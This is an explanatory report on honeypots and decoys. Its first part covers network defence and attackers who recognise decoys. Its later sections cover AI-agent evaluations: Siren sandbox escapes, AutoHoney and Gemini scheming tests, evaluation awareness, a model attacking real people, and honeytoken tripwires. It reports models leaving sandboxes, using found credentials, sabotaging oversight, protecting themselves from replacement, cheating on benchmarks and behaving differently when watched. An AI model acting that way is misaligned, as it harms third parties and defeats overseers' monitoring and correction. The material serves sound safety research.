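*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) extends the method to attackers that adapt and to a defender that can block suspicious traffic or redirect it to a honeypot. Learning still takes place in a simulation, because an attack or a response can take minutes on the virtual network but only milliseconds in the simulation. The learned strategies did only slightly worse on the virtual network than in the simulation.

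Hammar also tested what happens when the simulation is wrong. The theoretical guarantee is weak because, with his discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the probabilities of what happens next could change the predicted value by 99 times the largest single reward. That is nearly as much as any strategy can earn in total, which is at most 100 times that reward. In practice, wrong values for the attacker's chance of success noticeably changed the predicted performance, but the strategies learned from them did almost as well on the virtual network.

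The single-honeypot example is similar. A defender who believes the daily escape probability is 0.02 when it is actually 0.01 expects a net gain of 77 and stops after 3.5 days. The defender's actual net gain is 146, compared with 169 for stopping on the best day. A rough estimate of the escape risk can therefore be good enough for choosing when to eject a suspect, even if it is far too rough to predict the engagement's value.

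### Training without a simulation

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which policies succeeded only 66% of the time when researchers moved them from a simulation to a virtual network. Du and Kiekintveld therefore trained a defender directly on virtual copies of an eight-machine network, with real software and scripted users. Every five seconds the defender could isolate or restart a machine, monitor it more closely, set up a decoy or do nothing. Of the two scripted attackers, one withdrew at the first sign of a decoy and the other kept going if there was something valuable to take.

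The program learns a model of the network from these attacks and does most of its practice inside that model, which saves a great deal of time on the real copies. The losses after three days combine the attacker's progress with the disruption to users:

| Defender | Loss against the cautious attacker | Loss against the bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
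| Fixed rules using decoys | 138 | 88 |
| No action | 178 | 285 |

The fixed rules set up a honeypot and a false file, then isolate any machine where a decoy or another alarm goes off. They prevent more than two-thirds of the loss from the bold attacker but less than a quarter of the loss from the cautious one. FOE-Dreamer does far better against both. However, it sometimes uses up its decoys early or keeps isolating and restoring machines while it is unclear which attacker is present.

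In three days, eight copies running eight-minute attacks around the clock can complete about 4,000 attacks. No organisation will see that many comparable intrusions on its own network. During training, the program also learned from the attacker's true actions and targets, which can be known in a virtual network but not with a live intruder. Neither Du and Kiekintveld nor Hammar tested a defender on a production network.

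None of these defenders receives a reward for learning about the intruder. The experiments are good evidence that a program can learn when to act on uncertain alarms, but they don't show how long to keep a suspect to gather information. The defender still has to use its own judgement to set the value of that information, v, and the loss from an escape, L.

Part of L depends on how well the defender can clean up afterwards. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes a system that decides which server to repair first, has a small language model propose commands, and tries each command on a virtual copy before using it. In tests on a five-server network, it fully repaired the damage in about 90% of cases, while larger general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75%. Kreidl's argument for letting an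 attack run depends on a reset that works, and one failure in ten is a lot if the damage is serious. The system also plans badly when it misjudges the attacker's methods. A later design, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), replays the suspected attack on the copy to correct that judgement before planning the repair.

The escape probability, h, is easier to measure. Gao and colleagues run an attack repeatedly on the copy to estimate how likely it is to spread from one server to the next. A defender could estimate h the same way, by repeatedly attacking its own honeywall. To be 95% confident that the daily escape probability is below 1%, the defender would need about 300 simulated days without an escape, and the result would hold only for the kinds of attack it had tried.

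## When the suspect recognises the decoy

Most of the calculations so far assume that the suspect mistakes the decoy for a real system. If it might not, the defender has to consider how well the suspect can tell the two apart and what it is likely to do once it recognises a decoy.

### Disguises that sometimes fail

Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, describe a network in which every system is either normal or a honeypot. The defender can present each system as either kind, so it can disguise a honeypot as a normal system or a normal system as a honeypot. The attacker sees how the defender presents a system and also runs a test that may expose a disguise. It then attacks or withdraws. This is a signalling game with evidence, the evidence being the result of the test. In the main example the payoffs are:

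| | Attacker attacks | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal system | attacker +15, defender −10 | attacker 0, defender +1 |
| Honeypot | attacker −22, defender +5 | attacker 0, defender 0 |

Suppose first that the attacker has no test. In equilibrium the defender presents all its systems the same way, so the attacker can judge only by p, the share of normal systems. The attacker expects to gain by attacking if 15p > 22(1 − p), which holds when p is above about 59%. Below that share, the attacker attacks nothing and the defender's payoff is p. Above it, the attacker attacks everything and the defender's payoff is 5 − 15p. Raising the share of normal systems from 59% to 60% therefore cuts the defender's payoff from 0.59 to −4.

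Now give the attacker a test that detects 80% of disguises but also raises a false alarm on 50% of undisguised systems. With half the systems normal, the defender's payoff falls from 0.5 to about −2. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, derived formulas that explain the drop. If the test detects a share d of disguises and has a false-alarm rate f, with d + f greater than 1, then wherever the test influences the attacker's choice

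*share of normal systems attacked = d ÷ (d + f)*

*share of honeypots attacked = f ÷ (d + f)*

Here the attacker attacks 62% of normal systems and 38% of honeypots, where before it attacked nothing. The same formulas give the defender's payoff for other mixtures:

| Share of normal systems | Attacker has no test | Attacker has the test |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.9 |
| 58% | 0.58 | −2.5 |
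| 65% | −4.75 | −3.1 |
| 75% | −6.25 | −6.25 |

Even a poor test, one that is wrong about half of all honest systems, is enough to break the deterrence. To restore it, the defender would have to raise the share of honeypots from about 41% to 52%. Adding a few more would be wise, because near that threshold an attacker loses almost nothing by attacking, and Pawlick and Zhu point out that a malicious attacker might accept that small loss to inflict a large one on the defender.

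When between about 60% and 70% of the systems are real, the attacker's test for decoys helps the defender. The attacker would otherwise attack every system, but the test mistakes some real ones for decoys, so the attacker leaves them alone.

The 2018 paper applies the game to how busy a machine looks. Honeypots are usually idle, so the defender can run a program that simulates a user, but the attacker may notice that the activity is artificial. In the paper, the attacker's test detects 90% of disguises and has a false-alarm rate of 30%. The attacker should ignore this test when fewer than about 19% of systems are honeypots. If 10% are, and the defender disguises all of them, an alarm raises the probability of a honeypot only to 25%, and attacking still has an expected value of 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 22, or 5.75. A defender looking for rare intruders has the same problem with base rates. When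 decoys are that rare, spending more on disguising them doesn't help the defender against this attacker.

As the share of honeypots grows, the clues begin to matter, and the defender should mix its methods. When honeypots make up 28% of the systems, the defender should simulate activity on about half of them and make about 9% of its real systems look idle.

Pawlick and colleagues also found that the defender can do better when the attacker's test is more accurate. When 10% of systems are honeypots, an attacker with a very poor test ignores it and attacks everything, which gives the defender −8.5 with the payoffs above. If the test detected 95% of disguises with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the attacker would rely on it and spare about one real system in ten, raising the defender's payoff to about −8.0. They conclude that a defender should not always try to remove every clue, since clues sometimes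 deter attacks. The effect is small in this example, and it reverses at 40% honeypots, where the defender does best against the least accurate test.

The game covers one decision about one machine. The attacker can't stay and mislead the defender, and it learns nothing from being left alone.

### What the intruder infers from being left alone

An intruder that is still connected after a week has learned something about the defender. *Manipulating Adversary's Belief* (Horák, Zhu and Bošanský, 2017) describes the game mentioned earlier, in which the defender keeps only an intruder that is confident it is undetected. According to lecture slides from the Swedish research centre TECOSA (2022), the game is zero-sum and has no fixed end, later payoffs count for less, and only one side, here the defender, sees the full state. The intruder can only estimate the probability that it has been detected,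 and the defender's actions change that estimate.

For example, an intruder might think there is a 40% chance that the defender has detected it by the evening, then find that it still has access the next morning. If the defender always ejects intruders as soon as it detects them, the intruder can conclude that it has not been detected. If the defender ejects half of the intruders it detects overnight, the probability of detection falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If the defender never ejects anyone at night, the probability stays at 40%.

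When a defender quickly ejects most intruders, the few it keeps, which are the ones worth watching, grow more confident because they still have access. This effect weakens as keeping intruders becomes more common or better known. A defender who keeps nearly all of them can't expect continued access to reassure a well-informed intruder.

In practice the defender has to guess what the intruder believes from what it does, and zero-sum payoffs again describe a thief poorly.

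### Insiders who know that there are decoys

Employees may hear about the decoys from colleagues. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation*, divide insiders into selfish ones, who break rules for convenience or out of curiosity, and adversarial ones, who spy, steal or bear a grudge. In their model, the defender can vary how often real servers and honeypots show each pattern of features, including patterns that make a real server look like a honeypot. The defender can also make logging in slower or faster and misreport the share of honeypots.

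A selfish insider gains 1 from using a real server and loses 0.3 by touching a honeypot, so it uses a server unless the probability that the server is a honeypot is above 1/1.3, or 77%. An adversarial insider gains 0.9 and loses 1, so it avoids the server once that probability is above 0.9/1.9, or 47%. Between 47% and 77%, only selfish insiders use the servers. Contact with a decoy in that range is a sign of carelessness, and a defender who treated it as proof of spying would wrongly accuse selfish insiders.

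Slower logins are poorly targeted because they deter selfish insiders more than adversarial ones. Changing the pattern of features has limits too. If all insiders are adversarial, no pattern helps, because their interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. In the main example, 68% of insiders are adversarial, and by Huang and Zhu's formulas a pattern can help only if more than 47% of the machines are honeypots, which would be far more than an ordinary company has.

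The defender can avoid this by lying about the share of honeypots. Its best outcome in the model is to have no honeypots while every insider believes the share is just above 47%. The adversarial insiders then stay away, and the others work undisturbed. If the defender claims a share above 77%, the selfish insiders also stop using the servers and the defender's payoff falls to zero.

On average, the best choice of features raised the defender's payoff by 35.6%, and combining features with a false report raised it by 59.3%. These averages give equal weight to every possible share of honeypots, including networks made up almost entirely of them, so they are not forecasts for a real company. The model also leaves out insiders who act without thinking, who account for 62% of cases in the incident database that Huang and Zhu used. If the defender has no decoys, a bluff can deter a spy but can't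 reveal one.

### What people and AI agents do

Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, tested whether people change their strategy once they are in a decoy. They paid 18 people with hacking skills to break into up to three programs in turn and retrieve a hidden text (the "flag") from each. Each program had no defence, a filter for known attacks, or a honey-patch, which repairs the weakness but sends anyone who tries to exploit it to a decoy containing a false flag.

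| Defence | Attempts | Real flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 13 | – |
| Filter | 16 | 11 | – |
| Honey-patch | 18 | 0 | 12 |

No participant noticed that a flag was false until the researchers told them. One participant then escaped from the decoy, but the session was already over. The results fit the hypothesis that people who are unaware of a decoy carry on as before. Only this one case supports the more interesting hypothesis that people change their strategy when they become aware of a decoy, and Bhambri and colleagues rightly leave it open. The participants also had little reason to be suspicious, because the decoy gave them what they had come for.

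A warning about possible deception can hinder people even if they can't reliably identify the decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional security testers. Those told that there might be deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably pick out the decoys.

Cordeiro and colleagues tested AI attackers. Three open-weight language models each directed an attack program against eleven small networks. The networks contained different combinations of decoys, and some also had a real remote-login server. The program had two versions that differed only in the prompt. One gave the model only the raw results of its probes. The other also explained which results were known signs of a honeypot, which is much more than telling the model that decoys existed. Twelve rounds, which also included two existing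 attack tools for comparison, produced 1,544 reports.

| | Raw results only | Signs explained |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys correctly identified | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Remote-login decoys only | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Real login server called a decoy | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The signs appeared in nearly every case for both versions, so the uninformed models usually had the evidence but failed to interpret it. For remote-login servers, where the test included a real system for comparison, the likelihood ratio of a "honeypot" verdict rose from about 14 to about 140. The test included no real industrial equipment, so the false-alarm rate for the industrial decoys is unknown.

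Cordeiro and colleagues separated the effect of a warning from the effect of the explanation. After each attack, they asked the model for its next step, then asked again after telling it that honeypots were present. When its first answer was to attack, the warning changed it to avoidance in 23% of cases for the uninformed version and 40% for the informed one.

Recognition sometimes led to sabotage instead of retreat. The program also offered ways to sabotage a decoy, and the informed version used them in 655 of the 663 cases where it had the choice. One such attack stopped a decoy from working without leaving any entry in the decoy's own log, which is another reason to keep the records outside the decoy. The prompt described the work as an authorised test and supplied the means, so the high rate is weak evidence of what an agent would choose unprompted.

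Recognising decoys saves money for an attacker with a limited budget. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini, an early-2025 model, a list of eight decoys and 12 real, vulnerable machines. Detection software checked each machine before and after the agent entered it. The agent ranked its targets by how genuine they seemed, how serious their weaknesses were and how much it had already spent on them.

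The check before entry identified four of the eight decoys and rejected no real machine. The check after entry was right about all 16 machines it examined, but the test made this easy because the decoys' containment blocked outgoing connections, which the real machines allowed. With the second check, the agent's average spending on a decoy it had entered fell from $0.50 to $0.042. If what a defender learns is roughly proportional to what the attacker spends, this defender would learn about a twelfth as much.

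The agent spent the savings on real targets. With a budget of $5, it broke into an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 3.00 when it divided the money equally and 2.33 when it chose at random. It could break into only four of the 12. With $1, all three methods averaged 0.33, because that was hardly enough for one break-in. Xie and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the ranking is plausible.

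### What good behaviour in a decoy proves

Suppose that a hostile suspect recognises a decoy with probability r and then leaves the bait alone. If it doesn't recognise the decoy, it takes the bait with probability b. A harmless suspect never takes it. The probability that a hostile suspect gets through one trial with a clean record is

*1 − (1 − r) × b*

This is also the likelihood ratio of a clean trial in a sequential test like Wald's. Suppose b is 0.5 and the initial probability of hostility is 10%. If r is 0.2, roughly the rate for the uninformed models in *Rouxii*, each clean trial has a ratio of 0.6. Five independent clean trials have a combined ratio of 0.6⁵, or 0.078, which lowers the probability of hostility to about 0.9%. If r is 0.96, close to the informed rate, each clean trial has a ratio of 0.98, and five such trials lower the probability only to about 9%.

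| Recognition rate, r | After 5 independent clean trials | After 20 | Lower limit if the same suspects recognise every decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | almost 0 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| 0.96 | 9.1% | 6.9% | 9.6% |

To get down to 1%, a defender would need five clean trials at a recognition rate of 0.2 and 119 at a rate of 0.96.

The last column drops the assumption of independence. Here, one hostile suspect in five recognises every decoy and never takes the bait, while the other four recognise none. Repeated trials eventually expose the other four, so the probability that a suspect with a clean record is hostile levels off at 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2%. After five clean trials, nearly nine in ten of the remaining hostile suspects recognise the decoys.

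Real suspects are probably closer to the last column than to independence. In *Rouxii* a single explanation in the prompt raised recognition for every kind of decoy, and an attacker that has such knowledge in one trial will have it in the next. The same difficulty arises with AI models that behave well because they suspect a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Varying the decoys should help more than repeating them. The uninformed models recognised 68% of the remote-login decoys but only 11% of the others, so a suspect that passed a trial with a remote-login decoy might well have failed with one of the others.

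A defender also has to estimate r before drawing any conclusion from a clean record. One way is to give testers a hostile task in the decoy and count how many recognise it as a decoy. The testers need to know at least as much about decoys as the suspect does, or the estimate will be far too low.

### Whether to keep a suspect that may know

When choosing between watching and ejecting, the defender can account for the probability, q, that the suspect has recognised the decoy. In the earlier example, an hour of watching yielded $500 of information at a cost of $300 in staff time and expected harm. If a suspect that has recognised the decoy reveals nothing, the hour is worth $500 × (1 − q), and the defender should eject the suspect once q is above 40%. If it instead misleads the defender into $500 of useless repairs, the hour is worth $500 × (1 − 2q), and the limit falls to 20%.

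A suspect that has recognised the decoy may stop abruptly, switch from purposeful acts to aimless ones, or interfere with the decoy itself, but none of these signs is conclusive. Suppose the probability that the suspect has recognised the decoy, q, is 10%, and the suspect then stops abruptly. If stopping is four times as likely when a suspect has recognised the decoy as when it hasn't, q rises to about 31%. The defender should eject a suspect that might plant false information but can keep one that would at worst waste the defender's time.

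A suspect that knows the files are false can mislead the defender without losing anything, either by ignoring them or by stealing them to suggest the wrong motive. The defender should therefore give more weight to acts that reveal something the suspect values, such as a new tool or a server that it also uses elsewhere. If someone later tries a false password from the decoy on another system, that is better evidence that the deception worked than anything the suspect did while it might have been pretending.

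A decoy that the suspect has recognised may still protect the real systems, even if watching the suspect is no longer worthwhile. How well it does so depends on how often the attacker mistakes real systems for decoys. With *Rouxii*'s rates for remote-login servers, the formulas of the 2018 signalling game imply that an uninformed attacker would attack about 75% of real systems and an informed one about 98%. These figures are rough because they apply rates from one setting to a model of another, but an attacker that almost never mistakes a real machine for a decoy has little reason to leave real machines alone. The defender can respond by making some real machines look like decoys, as both signalling models and the duplicity game recommend, if the imitation is good enough to fool the attacker's test.

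The effect also depends on what the attacker already knew. An attacker that had never considered decoys may begin to doubt every other machine after finding one, while an attacker that knows how many decoys there are learns that each remaining machine is more likely to be real. With ten machines, five of them decoys, and the payoffs of Pawlick and Zhu, an attacker that can't tell the machines apart faces a 50% chance of a decoy and withdraws. After it identifies one decoy, four of the remaining nine machines are decoys, and it still withdraws. After it identifies two, only three of the remaining eight are decoys, and attacking all eight becomes worthwhile. A defender who ejects such a suspect should replace the decoys the suspect identified before it can return.

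## Decoys for AI agents

A company that tests its own AI model before release is also a defender watching a suspect, but it knows who the suspect is. It can run a thousand copies of the model through the same scenario, change one sentence and run them all again, as often as its computing budget allows. A defender can't do this with a real intruder. The company can also delay the release if it dislikes the results.

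A network defender uses a decoy to find out whether an intruder is hostile or harmless. The developer of an AI agent instead wants to know how often the model would do something it shouldn't in a given kind of situation. A single run can't show this, because the model may take the bait in one run and ignore it in the next. Its output is partly random, and small details of a task affect what it does.

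Low rates of misbehavior matter because a popular model works in millions of sessions. If it misbehaves in 1 session in 1,000, it will misbehave in about 1,000 of every million sessions. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent test runs with no misbehavior, and the result applies only to situations like those tested.

A developer can usually let each run of a well-sealed test continue to the end, because nobody's data is at stake. The main remaining worries are that the seal might fail and that the model might recognise the test.

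### Siren

AI agents often work in a sandbox, which limits the files, tools and networks they can reach, but sandboxes sometimes have weak points that nobody has noticed. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of what a model does when it finds one. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, describes a test with 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. Each has a routine software task inside and bait just outside that would make the task easier, such as a password, a file or an imitation internet service. The instructions never give the model permission to leave the sandbox, but they may add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios,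 so every model takes the same test. Six Claude models took it without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products.

Pogorelec's *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (2026) reports that each weakened sandbox runs inside a hardened virtual machine with no internet connection. That outer barrier is essential. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the models connected, and they broke into third parties' real systems.

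Siren has three measures, which 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, keeps apart:

- *Reaching outside* means that the model accesses, or tries to access, something beyond the inner boundary.
- *Use* means that it then does something with what it finds there.
- *Misaligned use* means that it uses outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

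News reports have mixed these up, and some published figures come from a separate Anthropic evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. By Faisal's account, the figures refer to the following:

| What the figure counts | Recent models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside, in Siren | 21–32% | – |
| Misaligned use, in Siren | 0.6–1.6% | 12.7% (Mythos 5.1), 25.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Any use of outside material, in the separate evaluation | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 5.1% (Sonnet 5.5) | 39% (Mythos 5) |

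The bait drew the recent models in the first two rows, Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, across the boundary in a fifth to a third of scenarios. A WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) says that these models "fell for the honeypot" 0.6 to 1.6% of the time, which would mislead a reader into thinking that the bait hardly ever worked.

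Dividing one range by the other gives about 2% to 8% as the share of the recent models' excursions that ended in misaligned use. If each scenario ran once, 0.6% is about ten cases and 1.6% is about 27, compared with roughly 440 for Mythos 5. The improvement over the older models is far too large to be chance. A ranking of the recent models by misaligned use would be much less reliable, especially since someone has to judge what counts as a reasonable reading of a task.

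Because every scenario is fixed, the researchers could also test changes to the wording. Removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing instructions to search thoroughly and report what was checked, along with statements that gave the model broad authority over its machine, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

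This suggests that much of the reaching outside happens because agents interpret their instructions broadly. An agent with broad authority over a machine and orders to search everywhere has some excuse for opening the wrong directory, like an employee who strays into a decoy folder, but much less excuse for using a password it finds there.

The models were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the prompt named its type and listed six rules about its boundary, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something that was missing. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. The third measure, Anthropic's auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three measures, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero for five of them and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

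It is less clear why the newer models do better even without this help. O'Rahilly told WIRED that Anthropic had added training on staying within boundaries, which could be a driving factor. If so, the low rates deserve some caution, because a model trained on tasks like Siren's may behave better in Siren than in situations its training did not cover. Anthropic warns that the results do not show how often escapes happen in real use.

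### Honeypots in working code

Siren's tasks take place in purpose-built environments. *AutoHoney* instead puts honeypots into the source code of software in real use. It looks for scheming, in which a model covertly acts on a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes, for example by disabling an oversight mechanism while appearing to tidy up some code.

The *AutoHoney* program generates such opportunities automatically, varies them and evaluates what the model does. Its researchers used four codebases and several leading models. They gave the models goals in one of three ways: through the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a task), through planted documentation, or through hints in the code itself. They call the result a prompted model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed to have a trait they want to study. The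 researchers then changed one factor at a time:

| Factor | Effect on the rate of scheming |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a conflicting goal | Strong |
| How severe the threat to the model or its goal is | Strong |
| How broad the task is | Strong |
| How urgent the task is | Limited |
| Which goal it has | Less than having one at all |

The weak effect of urgency agrees with Siren, where deadlines and cost warnings made little difference. The strong effect of threats agrees with Google DeepMind's *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, in which some Gemini models tried to protect themselves while summarising a budget that recommended replacing them. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) reduced sabotage from 6.2% of runs to 0.2%.

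*AutoHoney*'s rates don't measure how often a model would scheme without prompting. In rough terms,

*rate of scheming in use = share of cases in which the model has a conflicting goal × rate of scheming when it has one*

The experiment supplies the goal, so it measures only how often a model with that goal schemes, not how often such goals arise by themselves. Suppose that a model with a planted goal schemes in 30% of runs. The rate in actual use would be 0.3% if such goals arise by themselves in 1 case in 100, and zero if they never do.

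Even the second factor may not carry over. A goal in a prompt looks a lot like an instruction, and a model may pursue it out of obedience or because it thinks it is playing a role. *AutoHoney* found substantial scheming even when the goal was to promote mechanical pencils. A model is unlikely to care about mechanical pencils, so it was probably doing what it thought the prompt called for. A goal acquired in training might lead to more scheming or less.

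Prompted models are still useful for checking the decoy. If a model prompted with a planted goal never took the bait, an ordinary model's clean record would be no evidence of good behavior, because the bait might be too unappealing or too obviously a trap. Prompted models serve the same purpose as testers who attack a decoy for the defender before any real suspect arrives.

In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) tested Gemini models for scheming in codebases that Google uses for its own alignment research. They inserted no weaknesses because the work already offered opportunities to scheme. In one task, the model reviews a series of changes that includes an upgrade to the system that monitors for scheming. A model that wanted to escape this monitoring could find an excuse to reverse the upgrade, which a model just doing its job would have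 no reason to do.

Without special prompting, the Gemini models did not scheme. They sometimes did when the prompt gave them a hidden goal, such as legal personhood for language models, or encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation. The researchers argue that an unprompted model taking such bait would be strong evidence of misalignment. That inference seems right for bait this specific, but it would be wrong for Siren's first measure, which a well-meaning agent can trigger by searching thoroughly.

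### A model that suspects a test

These results depend on how well the decoys are disguised, because a model that recognises them, like any other suspect, can keep a clean record that proves little. But a model may also write that the task could be a test and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may likewise point out a suspected test, but it should behave as if the consequences could be real.

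In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the suspicion is connected to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. A model might refuse the bait because it suspects a test, or take it because it thinks nothing is at stake.

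The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they recognise a test. *AutoHoney* found that awareness usually suppresses scheming, but models sometimes schemed even though they had recognised the test. Gemini models also tended to act more safely when they recognised an evaluation, but sometimes they misbehaved because they had recognised it, for example after concluding that the scenario tested their ability to deceive and that they ought to pass.

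peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly, by adding one line to the start of a honeypot task. The line told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. It is also worrying that the model hardly ever cheated on most of peralice's honeypots but did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. It may have behaved well on the honeypots partly because they were honeypots.

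OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Simply telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially the other way. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

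This may explain some of the disagreement. The line that peralice added revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is close to naming its purpose. A model has a reason to finish the task by any means if it takes a safety test for a test of skill, and a reason to hold back if it takes it for a test of honesty. On this account, the model's guess about what the examiners want matters most.

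O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If that holds for Siren's scenarios, Siren's rates overestimate those in real use. Relying on this for every model would be risky, given how a single line affected Fable 5.2.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model cheats in 7% of runs when it believes it is in a test and 34% when it doesn't, and that it believes so in 90% of the decoy runs. The developer then measures 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%, or about 10%, when the rate in real use is 34%. If the two rates were swapped, the developer would measure about 31% when the rate in real use is 7%. The developer can't tell from the 90% alone whether the measured rate is too low or too high. It has to run the same task with and without cues about the test, as peralice did, and repeat this for each new model, since Fable 5.1 and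 5.2 reacted so differently.

Making the decoy more realistic also helps. Krakovna and colleagues report that models showed low rates of awareness of being tested in Google's own code, and when they did suspect a test, the added prompting was the usual cause. According to a discussion below the Google DeepMind post, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used a harder check. It showed the model two transcripts, one from the test and one from real use, and asked it to tell them apart. The DeepMind researchers regard the result as an upper limit on awareness, possibly a loose one, because the comparison gives the model a hint it would not have during a task.

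Bad behaviour in a decoy is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model through simulated versions of the same test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that can convince itself that real people are simulated is dangerous whether or not it has a hidden goal. The researchers recommend counting such attacks as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

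Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. If a model stops writing down its suspicions, a developer has to find them in its internal states, which is much harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

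### Stopping at the first touch

Once an agent is doing real work, the developer or its customers may prefer to stop it as soon as it crosses a boundary. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) proposes doing this with honeytokens, such as fake passwords and access keys.

An agent works in a loop in which the model issues a command, the computer runs it, and the output goes back to the model in the next request. The defender plants a random string somewhere the agent should not look, such as in a directory outside its sandbox or in the name of a server it should never use. If the agent reads the string, a filter detects it in the next request and returns an error, so the request never reaches the model and the agent stops. Fake credentials can raise a second alarm if anyone tries to use them, because the defender also monitors the services they appear to unlock. The first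 alarm corresponds roughly to reaching outside in Siren, and the second to use.

The filter acts after the command has run, so it cannot undo anything the command did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another Anthropic safeguard, for the company's own tests, that acts earlier. A classifier looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. If it flags any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Recognising a suspicious action in advance is harder than finding a known string, which is all the honeytoken filter has to do.

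Anthropic replayed 1,753 recorded Siren sessions to estimate how well honeytokens would work. The agent had reached outside the inner sandbox in 1,294 of them. The filter would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those (93%) and missed the other 85. Pogorelec reports that the model had already seen the secret in 11 of the 1,209.

A replay is weaker evidence than a live trial because it cannot show what the agent would have done after the error. Anthropic warns that a model which delegates work to other agents may see them fail and look for a way around the block. Anthropic's filter therefore repeats the planted string in the error message by default, so that the supervising agent is blocked too if it passes the message on. The sessions were also unusual in that agents reached outside in 74% of them, more than twice the highest rate for the recent models in Siren. The 93% is therefore a reasonable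 first estimate of how often a honeytoken would stop an agent that has already reached outside, but it does not measure how often agents do so.

The method has its own drawbacks. Anyone who learns the string can put it into an organisation's prompts, which blocks the organisation's requests until it changes the string. An agent told to search everywhere may also come across planted items far more often than a human employee would, so accessing one is weaker evidence of bad intent.

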